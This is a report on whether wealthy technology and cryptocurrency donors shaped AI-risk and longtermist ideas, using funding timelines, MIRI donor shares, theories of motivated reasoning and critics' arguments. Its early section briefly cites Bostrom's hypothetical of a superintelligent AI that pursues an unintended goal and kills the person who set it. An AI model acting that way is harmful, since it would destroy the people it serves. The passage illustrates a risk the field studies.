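# Technology Wealth and the Funding of AI-Risk and Longtermist Ideas: What the Record Shows About Motivated Justification

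## What is alleged and what the terms mean

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. A research field has formed around it since the early 2000s. Over roughly the same period, philosophers have developed longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. People who got rich in technology or cryptocurrency provided much of the money for both, and critics allege that the money shaped the ideas. The harshest version of the charge is that the donors first settled on a priority that suited them, and the philosophy came later to justify it. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) describes longtermism as the main ideological instrument AI companies use to launder their reputations. The same funding is also consistent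 with a more charitable explanation, that the arguments came first and persuaded the donors.

### The ideas

The fear behind AI risk is that a machine far more capable than people will have goals its makers did not intend. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early example in which a superintelligent machine, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Existential risk is a wider category, which the paper defines as anything that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The concern about AI has since spread well beyond philosophy. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement placing extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according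 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Effective altruism is a movement, dating from around 2009, that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its usual history starts with Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty and continues with Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who founded Giving What We Can. Crary objects that this history leaves out the movement's roots in online circles that were already discussing AI. If Crary is right, AI was less of a late addition to the movement's concerns than it looks.

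*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contrasts the usual planning horizon of decades, or perhaps a century, with longtermism's concern for effects thousands or even millions of years away. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) states this as two conditions on those decisions: every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The "far future" is everything after some distant date, say 100 years from now.

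The argument for it is largely arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for near-term good. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with the number of people who may live in the future. In the smallest scenario they tabulate, humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, and 10^14 people are still to come. If extinction would lose all of those lives, then spending $100 on preventing it does as much good as spending $100 on bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by 2.5 × 10^-16, or one part in four quadrillion. Other scenarios are far larger, and some include digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulations that might be conscious or have interests that count morally. The largest of these reaches 10^45 lives. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument may depend on a controversial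 assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

People can worry about AI without relying on this arithmetic. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, an essay on a discussion site for effective altruists, supports this point with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If it could arrive that soon, someone who cared only about people now alive could still consider AI risk one of their top priorities. A donor can therefore fund AI safety research without being a longtermist of any kind, so evidence about why people fund the research is not automatically evidence about longtermism.

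### The donors and the puzzle

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through Good Ventures, the foundation he shares with Cari Tuna. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises the foundation. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and funded the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant programme that ran from February 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. A federal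 appeals court has since upheld the conviction, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

People are suspicious partly because of the order of events. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the future of humanity was at stake in the design of AI. Greaves and MacAskill published their full philosophical defence of strong longtermism twenty years later, as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research institute that produced much of the academic work on longtermism. Technology money supported both MIRI and the Oxford institute. So the practical conclusion was in print, and had backers, long before the most careful argument for it.

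The gap is smaller than those two dates suggest. Greaves and MacAskill name a 2003 article by Bostrom and a 2013 thesis by Nick Beckstead as precedents. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet*, a post on the same discussion site, notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the value of far-future lives in connection with human extinction in 1984. Parfit's discussion came before MIRI existed, and only the detailed defence came late. Whether that is suspicious depends on what, if anything, is wrong with finding an argument for something one already believes.

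### Wanting a conclusion and already having one

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The standard account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes reasoning that aims at an accurate answer from reasoning that aims at a particular answer. The critics have the second kind in mind. For instance, a person who wants to believe in their own academic prospects may remember more past successes than failures. The person does not notice that this search of memory was lopsided, and so keeps what psychologists call an "illusion of objectivity". But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a case that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer.

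A post hoc justification is an argument that someone supplies for a conclusion they already hold. It differs from motivated reasoning, and either can occur without the other. For example, a retired mechanic hears a rattle in his neighbour's old car and knows at once that an exhaust mount has broken. He works out his reasons, such as the pitch of the noise and the way it fades at speed, only when she asks how he can tell. His argument is post hoc but not motivated, because he had no wish for the mount to be broken. The neighbour, meanwhile, hasn't made up her mind whether the car will last another winter, but she hopes it will because a new one is expensive. She reads the service record, lingers over the new tyres, hurries past the note about rust, and concludes that the car will last. That conclusion may well be correct, but her reasoning is motivated. It is not post hoc, because she had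 no conclusion until she had read the record.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, propose two questions that distinguish the neighbour from the owner. The first is whether the person would have stayed about as confident without the stated reasons. The neighbour would have, but the owner would have given up hope if the inspection had failed. The second is whether the person would have found those reasons good enough without the preference. The owner would not have, and the neighbour had no preference to begin with. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the answers as symptoms, not as a definition. They use "rationalization" only when a thinker looks for reasons after coming to favour a conclusion and something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest, steers the search. Post hoc reasoning by itself, they say, is often perfectly permissible,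 and it is quite ordinary for philosophers to start with a strong hunch and spend years looking for the argument.

Two cautions apply to the donors. First, in an earlier post, *What is "Rationalization"?*, Schwitzgebel (2007) noted that a person can want an answer without being bound to reach it. Someone who hopes it is fine to ask a colleague on a date may conclude that it is, but might still have concluded the opposite if the facts had been different. Proof that a donor stood to gain from an idea therefore shows, at most, that the donor had a reason to want it to be true. Second, Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s objected that in every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning, people might have drawn the flattering conclusion because their prior beliefs made it plausible. Either explanation could apply to technology founders. They may believe that AI will decide the future because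 the idea flatters their industry, or because a career in software has given them beliefs that make it look likely.

### Four different claims

The allegation that money shaped the ideas can mean at least four things, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

One claim, which this report calls influence, is that the donors' interests changed what the recipients believed. A researcher takes a grant, has some idea of what the donor would like to be true, and over the years comes to believe it. The biased search that Kunda describes would be enough to cause this, without anyone lying or giving an order.

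Selection can occur even if every recipient thinks independently. Donors support people who already hold a view, people with rival views go without funding, and the favoured view becomes common among those who have salaries and platforms. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an earlier article by Crary, comes close to describing selection when it attributes effective altruism's success in raising money to its affinity with existing political and economic systems.

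A more modest possibility is enlargement, meaning that the money only expanded what would have existed anyway. Without it, the same views would have been held in the same proportions, but fewer people would have worked on them full time. This reading is the most comfortable for the recipients, but it is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened if the donors had never given.

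Adoption is the claim that donors took up the ideas to justify what they already wanted to do, such as building AI or accumulating a fortune. Crary makes a charge of this sort in saying that longtermist reasoning seems to license AI leaders to rank their project above the harms it may cause. Such a donor could still be sincere. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes people who act first, then construct the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often come to hold them sincerely. If Kunda is right that people can believe what they want only when they can find a respectable case for it, published philosophy widens the range of convenient conclusions a donor can believe.

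More than one of these may be true, and different ones may be true of different donors. Each leads to different expectations, which the table lists for four kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Timing | Donors' interests | When a donor leaves | Dissent among recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Recipients' views move towards the donor's after the money arrives | Recipients' conclusions come to favour what the donor owns or plans | Views drift back, or towards the next funder's | Becomes rarer after funding, above all where the donor has a stake |
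| Selection | Each recipient held the view before the grant; the mix of views in the field changes afterwards | Grants follow the donor's interests, or just the donor's convictions | Recipients keep their views but may lose their posts; the mix shifts again | Sincere agreement among recipients; critics mostly work without the donor's money |
| Enlargement | The views and their mix both come before the money; only the volume grows | No particular connection | The field shrinks, or other funders step in, with the mix unchanged | About as common as among similar researchers without the money |
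| Adoption | The donor's plans or investments come before the donor's interest in the ideas | The donor uses the convenient parts and neglects the costly ones | The donor drops the ideas once they become a burden | No clear prediction |

"Interests" in the table can include more than money. Kunda counts any wish about the outcome as a motive, which would include wanting to feel that one's industry is decisive for history. Outsiders can check only the financial interests, by comparing what a donor owns with what the donor's grants promote.

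Some frequently cited evidence fits more than one of the claims. A survey showing that grant recipients agree with their donor fits influence and selection equally well; separating the two requires a record of what the recipients thought before they had the money. Separating selection from enlargement requires a comparison with researchers whom the donors passed over. When a donor goes bankrupt or loses interest, the recipients no longer have that donor to please, so their later views provide about as close to a real-world test as we can get of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's question about reasoning without the preference. Those views still need careful interpretation, because a researcher who spent ten years on a topic has a career invested in it and may keep defending the view for that reason long after the grants have stopped.

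## When the ideas appeared and when the money came

Money can lead a researcher to adopt an idea only if it arrives before the researcher holds that idea, so the first test of the four claims is to compare dates. The table lists the main ideas alongside the main gifts. Most of its dates up to 2013 come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which covers MIRI's early publications, staff and fundraising almost month by month.

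| Date | Ideas | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | Yudkowsky writes "Staring into the Singularity" and "Coding a Transhuman AI" | |
| July 2000 | MIRI (then the Singularity Institute) sets out to create a friendly, self-improving AI | Brian and Sabine Atkins found MIRI with Yudkowsky |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* | MIRI starts accepting donations |
| 2002–03 | Bostrom publishes papers on existential risk and on the value of future lives | |
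| Dec 2005 – Feb 2006 | | Thiel matches gifts to MIRI, up to $100,000 |
| Dec 2010 – Jan 2011 | | Tallinn and Edwin Evans match gifts to MIRI, up to $125,000 |
| 2012 | Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell publishes a critique of MIRI | Tallinn co-founds the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge |
| 2013 | Beckstead completes his thesis on the far future | |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes a book on superintelligence | Tallinn co-founds the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit |
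| 2015 | | Elon Musk gives the Future of Life Institute $10 million; Open Philanthropy starts funding AI work |
| 2016 | | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $500,000 |
| 2017 | MacAskill and Ord coin the word "longtermism" at about this time | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $3.75 million, and about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford |
| 2018 | The Global Priorities Institute opens | Open Philanthropy gives it more than $2 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute a much larger second grant |
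| 2019 | Greaves and MacAskill circulate the first version of their paper | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $2.65 million |
| 2020 | | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $7.7 million |
| 2022 | | The FTX Future Fund opens in February and collapses in November |
| 2025 | | Coefficient Giving commits $351 million to AI safety |
| 2026 | | Coefficient Giving is on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety |

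The two columns overlap more than the layout suggests, because the Atkinses and Tallinn were founders as well as donors. They supplied both the money and the conviction.

### MIRI before the large donors

MIRI began as a plan to build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" at 17 and spent the next few years drafting designs for such an AI. He and the Atkinses founded the institute on 27 July 2000. It began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. A draft of *Creating Friendly AI* came out ten days later, and the full version followed in June.

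Yudkowsky's concern about AI was still developing. Timelines dates his "naturalistic awakening", when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, to between 2000 and 2003. If that is right, he may have had an institute and backers before he had fully worked out why the project was dangerous. The Atkinses are the only donors in the table who gave early enough to have influenced his thinking on this. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur, so even this first support came from technology.

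Their money probably did not create the worry. They had signed up to create a superhuman AI, and their project became harder when they discovered that such a machine would be unsafe by default. A sceptic might answer that danger gives a small institute a reason to exist and helps it raise funds. But the idea of the danger was older than 2000. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom reached the subject through academic philosophy, and his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) already argued that the number of future lives at stake makes safety matter far more than speed.

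Thiel's first recorded gift came four and a half years after *Creating Friendly AI*. He matched donations to MIRI up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and joined its board of advisers during the drive. The first Singularity Summit, a conference MIRI ran until 2012, followed in May.

MIRI's official mission changed after Thiel became a donor. In 2007 it widened from creating a friendly AI to developing safe AI and fostering a community of researchers around it. In 2010 MIRI added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. The timing is consistent with a donor's influence, but also with several more years of thought by a founder who had already written in 2001 that humanity's future was at stake. Nothing in the chronology connects the new wording to Thiel.

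Tallinn and Evans, another entrepreneur, ran their matching drive five years after Thiel's. In May and June 2011 Tallinn corresponded about MIRI's work with Karnofsky, whose organisation GiveWell evaluates charities. A year later Karnofsky explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI. GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures later grew into Open Philanthropy, which made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in 2016 despite what it called strong reservations. So Karnofsky had been discussing MIRI's work for about five years before Open Philanthropy funded it.

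### What MIRI's contributor list shows

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the lifetime totals of supporters who have given at least $5,000 and wish to be named. In the 30 April 2026 version, those totals add up to just under $40 million. They include matching funds that a donor's gift attracted, so they don't show exactly how much each donor gave.

The list lacks MIRI's largest donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, above Open Philanthropy. The donors on that page whose totals are public appear in descending order of amount given, so the anonymous investor probably gave more than $15.9 million. By the same reasoning, two other anonymous Ethereum investors gave at least $2.7 million between them. Including all three brings MIRI's total from donors of this size to at least $58.5 million and lowers every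 other donor's share.

| Donor | Lifetime total | Share of named gifts | Largest possible share with anonymous gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | 40% | 27% |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $5,411,216 | 14% | 9% |
| Tallinn: $1,631,447 directly, $3,372,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $5,003,447 | 13% | 9% |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | 4% | 3% |
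| Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm | $132,226 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Thiel and Bankman-Fried, two of the most notorious donors, together gave about 3% of the money. Bankman-Fried's contribution was too small to have influenced what MIRI's researchers thought. The largest source was cryptocurrency. The three anonymous investors, along with Buterin, Alameda and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems, gave at least about $25 million, well above Open Philanthropy's total.

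Thiel's share of MIRI's lifetime income understates his early importance, however, because it weights a dollar from 2006 the same as a dollar from 2021. His support ran until 2015, and Open Philanthropy first gave to MIRI in 2016. For much of MIRI's first fifteen years, he must have supplied well over 3% of its income. If a donor shaped MIRI while its ideas were still forming, Thiel is a better candidate than Moskovitz, even though Moskovitz's foundation gave ten times as much.

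Open Philanthropy's support came late and mostly in large grants. Its 2016 grant, the three renewals of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and a $150,000 grant for retraining researchers total $14.8 million, or 93% of the total on MIRI's list. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), it was by then aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. That share was enough to give it real leverage over MIRI, but MIRI had already been making much the same argument for sixteen years.

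### The money after 2015

Musk's $10 million, announced in January 2015, was about six times everything the Thiel Foundation ever gave MIRI. That summer the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million, most of it Musk's, among 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the same effort, the largest of its six grants to the institute, which total $1,912,000. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that this early work "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. That is fair as a claim about scale, but as an account of the field's origins it leaves out at least a decade of giving by Thiel and Tallinn, and the years before either of them gave.

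In Oxford the money was closer in time to the ideas. Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Humanity Institute from 2017 and the Global Priorities Institute from 2018. Greaves and MacAskill first circulated their paper in 2019 and revised it in 2021. The FTX Future Fund committed more than $130 million in its first four months, far more than Thiel or Musk had given, but it opened three years after the paper first circulated, so it could not have prompted it.

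The sums have since become much larger. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024. The figure rose to $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the grantmaker expects it to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. One recent grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is ten times Open Philanthropy's lifetime support for MIRI. The speed of the increase seems to have surprised Coefficient Giving, because Berger had warned in his March letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

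Other funders are small by comparison. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of who funds the field, lists best guesses for 2025 that total roughly $550 million. Of that, $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, using a slightly wider definition than Coefficient Giving's own. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million across 89 grants. Coefficient Giving therefore supplied around 70% of the philanthropic money, which lends some support to the suspicion that one donor's tastes set the direction of AI safety research. But other funders are growing faster, and on the digest's estimates Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 56% in 2026.

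Philanthropy is only part of the total, though. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. It finds that funding and research generally "almost never arrive together", which fits MIRI's early years well.

### Counting the total

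The best-known attempt to total this funding comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the AI-risk movement. She has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI risk and their donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that by November 2025 she had traced more than $1 billion to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and others. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion.

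The new figure includes money that donors are projected to give but have not yet given. It also includes transfers between related bodies, so the same dollar can be counted more than once.

MIRI's list shows how easily double counting can arise. The Future of Life Institute appears there as a donor of $412,252, but it had received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Adding up what each organisation gave away would count twice any dollar that went from Open Philanthropy through the institute to MIRI. The same could happen with the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that has given MIRI $788,994 of other people's donations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns of such double counting but says it probably doesn't change the overall picture much.

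Projections matter more, at least in a year like 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates for this year total about $1.8 billion, more than three times its figure for 2025, and some are rough. Its $350 million estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from doubling the figure for the first half of the year. Even firmly committed money may take years to arrive. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years, and its grant of over $70 million to the safety lab Redwood Research covers two.

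Coefficient Giving's own figures allow a rough check of Weiss-Blatt's total. Its AI commitments for 2024, 2025 and 2026 come to a little over $1.5 billion if this year goes as planned. That is about half of her total from one grantmaker in three years, so her figure is plausible. But two thirds of that $1.5 billion is for 2026. A tally that stopped at the end of 2025 would be far lower, and it would be a better measure of the money that could have shaped the ideas people argue about today.

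The Bull Moose Project gives a larger figure, reporting that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s story about the report deceptive. It seems unlikely that the $5.9 billion was spent on AI risk alone, because Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion to all causes since it began, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and much of that went to work on malaria, vaccines and farm animals.

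### How much of Moskovitz and Tuna's money went elsewhere

Moskovitz and Tuna were philanthropists for some years before they funded any AI work. They created Good Ventures in May 2011, according to Stanford GSB's *Good Ventures*, and made their first AI grants in 2015. They have now given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In that interview, Tuna says her own focus for most of her time in philanthropy was global health and development.

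Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025. About a third of that, $351 million, went to AI, and the rest went to causes such as global health, farm animal welfare, housing reform and scientific research.

Those proportions cover all of Coefficient Giving's donors. Over $200 million of the 2025 money came from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, which leaves about $800 million from the couple. About 44% of the couple's money went to AI if none of the outside money did, and about 19% if all of it did. In either case, more than half of their giving that year went to other causes.

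The AI share has been rising. Coefficient Giving's total grew by over 50% in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of about $650 million, with roughly a quarter going to AI. Good Ventures gave $203.4 million for international development in 2024, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*, so development alone received more than AI that year.

This year, funding for AI and global health is close to level. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off increase in global health funding to $1 billion, from an earlier commitment of $175 million. Biosecurity had received more than $150 million by the time of the grantmaker's AI update. If AI ends the year at just over $1 billion, it will account for a little under half of the total for the three areas. These commitments already exceed the $2 billion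 that Smith reported Coefficient Giving was on track to give away in 2026, probably because it will pay out some of them in later years.

The couple gave mostly to malaria and chicken welfare, which doesn't fit the picture of technologists who care only about machines. But the AI safety field was so small in 2025 that a third of $1 billion was enough to dominate its funding. The couple's share of the field's money matters more for what researchers came to believe than the share of their giving that went to AI.

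### What the order settles

The dates rule out the simplest version of the allegation, that rich technologists invented the worry about AI and paid others to repeat it. Good had stated the worry by 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published their own versions by 2002. Thiel's first recorded gift came in 2005, Tallinn's matching drive in 2010 and Open Philanthropy's first AI grant in 2015. The only money in the table from before Thiel's gift came from the Atkinses, who had joined a project to build AI.

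The dates allow much more scope for money to have influenced the later philosophy than the earlier ideas. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI work for about two years by the time MacAskill and Ord coined the term "longtermism". It was already funding the Global Priorities Institute when Greaves and MacAskill circulated their paper there. The sequence would be the same whether the funding changed philosophers' views, went to philosophers who already held those views, or expanded work already under way.

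Beckstead's career makes it look less likely that donors influenced the argument, at least in his case. He finished his thesis in 2013, two years before Open Philanthropy made an AI grant. He was later the investigator on its $3.75 million grant to MIRI, by 2017, and ran the FTX Future Fund in 2022. The dates cannot show whether an equally good thesis with the opposite conclusion would have got him the same jobs.

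## The case that donors' interests produced the priorities

Dates cannot explain why donors preferred these ideas to others, so critics who blame the donors' interests argue mainly from the content of the ideas. Rich technologists could fund any cause, and the critics find it suspicious that so many chose a philosophy that treats their own industry as central to history and requires them to give up so little. On this view, donors could have produced the priorities just by paying for more of the work they liked.

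### Computer scientists who recommend computer science

Dylan Matthews, then a reporter at Vox, wrote in August 2015 that effective altruism's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015) quotes the passage. Matthews had just spent a weekend at an effective altruism conference on a Google campus in California. *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (NextBillion, 2015) reprints his opening scene, in which an organiser tells the audience that everyone there is trying to work out how to save the world. Matthews left worried because the computer science graduates had persuaded one another that the way to save the world was computer science research.

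He was criticizing the movement's members rather than its donors. Of the four claims, his is closest to influence, except that the interests are the believers' own. A programmer who concludes that programmers will save the world gains importance from that conclusion, whether or not a donor pays for it. Selection would look much the same to someone in the audience, because a movement that recruits programmers will talk a lot about computers.

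Matthews's evidence was what he saw and heard at one conference, but he also made an argument, in an exchange that *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball 2021) reprints. People told him that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk outweighs fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might exist in the future. He answered that the same logic could defend just about anything. With 10^52 lives, lowering the probability of extinction by 10^-40 saves a trillion lives in expectation, and nobody could tell whether a given project lowers it by that much. If the arithmetic cannot justify choosing AI over some rival long shot, something else must explain the choice, and the attendees' interests are an obvious candidate.

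The priorities may have explanations other than donors' interests. People who understand computers may be the first to notice a danger from them. Many of those who worry about AI also think the probability of disaster is far from minuscule. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg in 2025 that even AI developers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at a few percent. If the chance is that high, work on AI risk can be justified without counting 10^52 future people.

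Effective altruists took the criticism fairly well. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply by several of them, called the article well worth reading. Matthews, the best-known early critic, had agreed with the movement's aims all along. He now manages a fund at the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, according to YesPress' *Dylan Matthews*.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, extended the charge from one conference to a whole intellectual tradition. Their 2024 paper calls it the "TESCREAL bundle", after the initials of seven overlapping movements. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article by Torres, explains them in turn:

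- Transhumanism is the project of re-engineering human beings with technology.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological progress will outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI starts improving itself.
- Cosmism adds the aim of spreading through space and remaking the universe.
- Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning.
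- Effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of task. They argue that this race descends from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they also argue that the people building AGI use talk of "safety" to evade accountability. This is the adoption claim, one of the four claims.

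They draw their evidence from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about financial ties, and histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they name eight current or former billionaires, including Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Most of that cannot be philanthropy for AI safety, since even Weiss-Blatt's tally is below $3 billion. The rest is presumably investment in AI companies and other technology ventures, which is a different kind of support.

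At a 2023 event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru called the bundle a secular religion that suits billionaires, because nobody in it tells them to stop being billionaires or to give their wealth to people alive today. Her example was Elon Musk, whose company faced a large racial discrimination case in California. She argued that a philosophy about saving all of humanity lets him treat problems at his own factory as minor.

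That explanation fits Musk better than it fits Moskovitz and Tuna, whose 2025 giving went mostly to causes other than AI, including the health of poor people alive today. Gebru also hinted that funding had influenced researchers' views. She said AI researchers had been able to avoid these ideas a decade earlier, but the believers had since moved to the forefront of the field's funding. She gave no example of a researcher who changed their mind for money. The convert she discussed most was Yoshua Bengio, whose change of view she traced to conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

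Torres mostly describes the ideas as driving the funding. Torres writes that the profit motive is only part of the explanation for the AGI race and that the ideologies are just as integral. At the 2023 event, Torres recalled that longtermists had once struggled to get powerful people to take superintelligence seriously. Readers have sometimes drawn a cruder conclusion. Morris's sympathetic commentary, *What is TESCREALism?*, describes the discussion of AI's existential risk as substantially funded by Thiel, but even at MIRI, Thiel's foundation supplied only about 4% of the named gifts.

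Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the term "TESCREAL" is informative. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who has endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay AGI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. Torres replies that the two want the same technological utopia and disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. Even if Torres is right, a worldview shared by people who fund efforts to slow AI down and people who fund efforts to speed it up cannot explain why any of them chose one side.

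### A philosophy that leaves the economy alone

Crary's argument depends less on what the donors believe. By 2023 journalists were accusing longtermists of indulging their donors' fantasies and ignoring where the money came from. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* she accepts that criticism but thinks it misses the main point. She argues that longtermism succeeded because it is compatible with the economic arrangements that made its donors rich, and not at all because of its quality as moral philosophy. This kind of selection can happen even if everyone involved is honest, and Crary grants that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere.

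Some of her evidence is financial. The FTX Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and similar projects, all at organisations with ties to MacAskill, who also advised the fund. Those ties are uncomfortably close. But MacAskill's case for strong longtermism predates the fund, and Bankman-Fried was a student without a fortune when MacAskill advised him in 2012 to earn money in order to give it away. MacAskill is therefore more likely to have shaped Bankman-Fried's philosophy than the other way round.

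Crary's better evidence concerns climate change. Ord and MacAskill both rank it below AI and engineered pathogens as a threat to human survival. The remedies they discuss, such as clean energy and international agreements on emissions, work within the existing economy. Crary thinks serious action would require social changes repugnant to the billionaires they court. She sees no good reason to rank AI above the environment, except perhaps that AI looks like a problem longtermists already have the tools to solve.

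Her explanation is needed only if the ranking is wrong on its merits. Ord's stated reason is that environmental damage is unlikely to kill everyone directly, though it might cause political instability that leads to something worse. A philosopher with no donors could believe that. MacAskill has also written that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, a claim unlikely to reassure the rich. Crary dismisses it as empty rhetoric because MacAskill's practical advice is to donate to effective non-profits.

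In her 2026 talk, Crary adds that Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list as a graduate student, and that in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and began recasting its ideas for academic philosophers. On her account, technology leaders who later praised longtermism were admiring a respectable version of ideas that had circulated in Silicon Valley for decades. Musk called Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* "likely the most important paper ever written", and in 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute $650 million.

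This history makes influence less likely, because the ideas were circulating before most of these donors had fortunes, but it fits selection and adoption well. It also suggests that the donors and the ideas came from the same culture, in which case they would have suited each other even if the donors had given nothing.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, makes the argument from convenience most directly. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that longtermist ethics focuses on risks that "don't threaten current business models or investor returns". On this argument, profits are safe if superintelligent AI stays under control, and they no longer matter if it escapes control and kills everyone. A company can therefore worry about extinction without hurting its near-term earnings, and look responsible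 while it avoids questions about the harm it does now.

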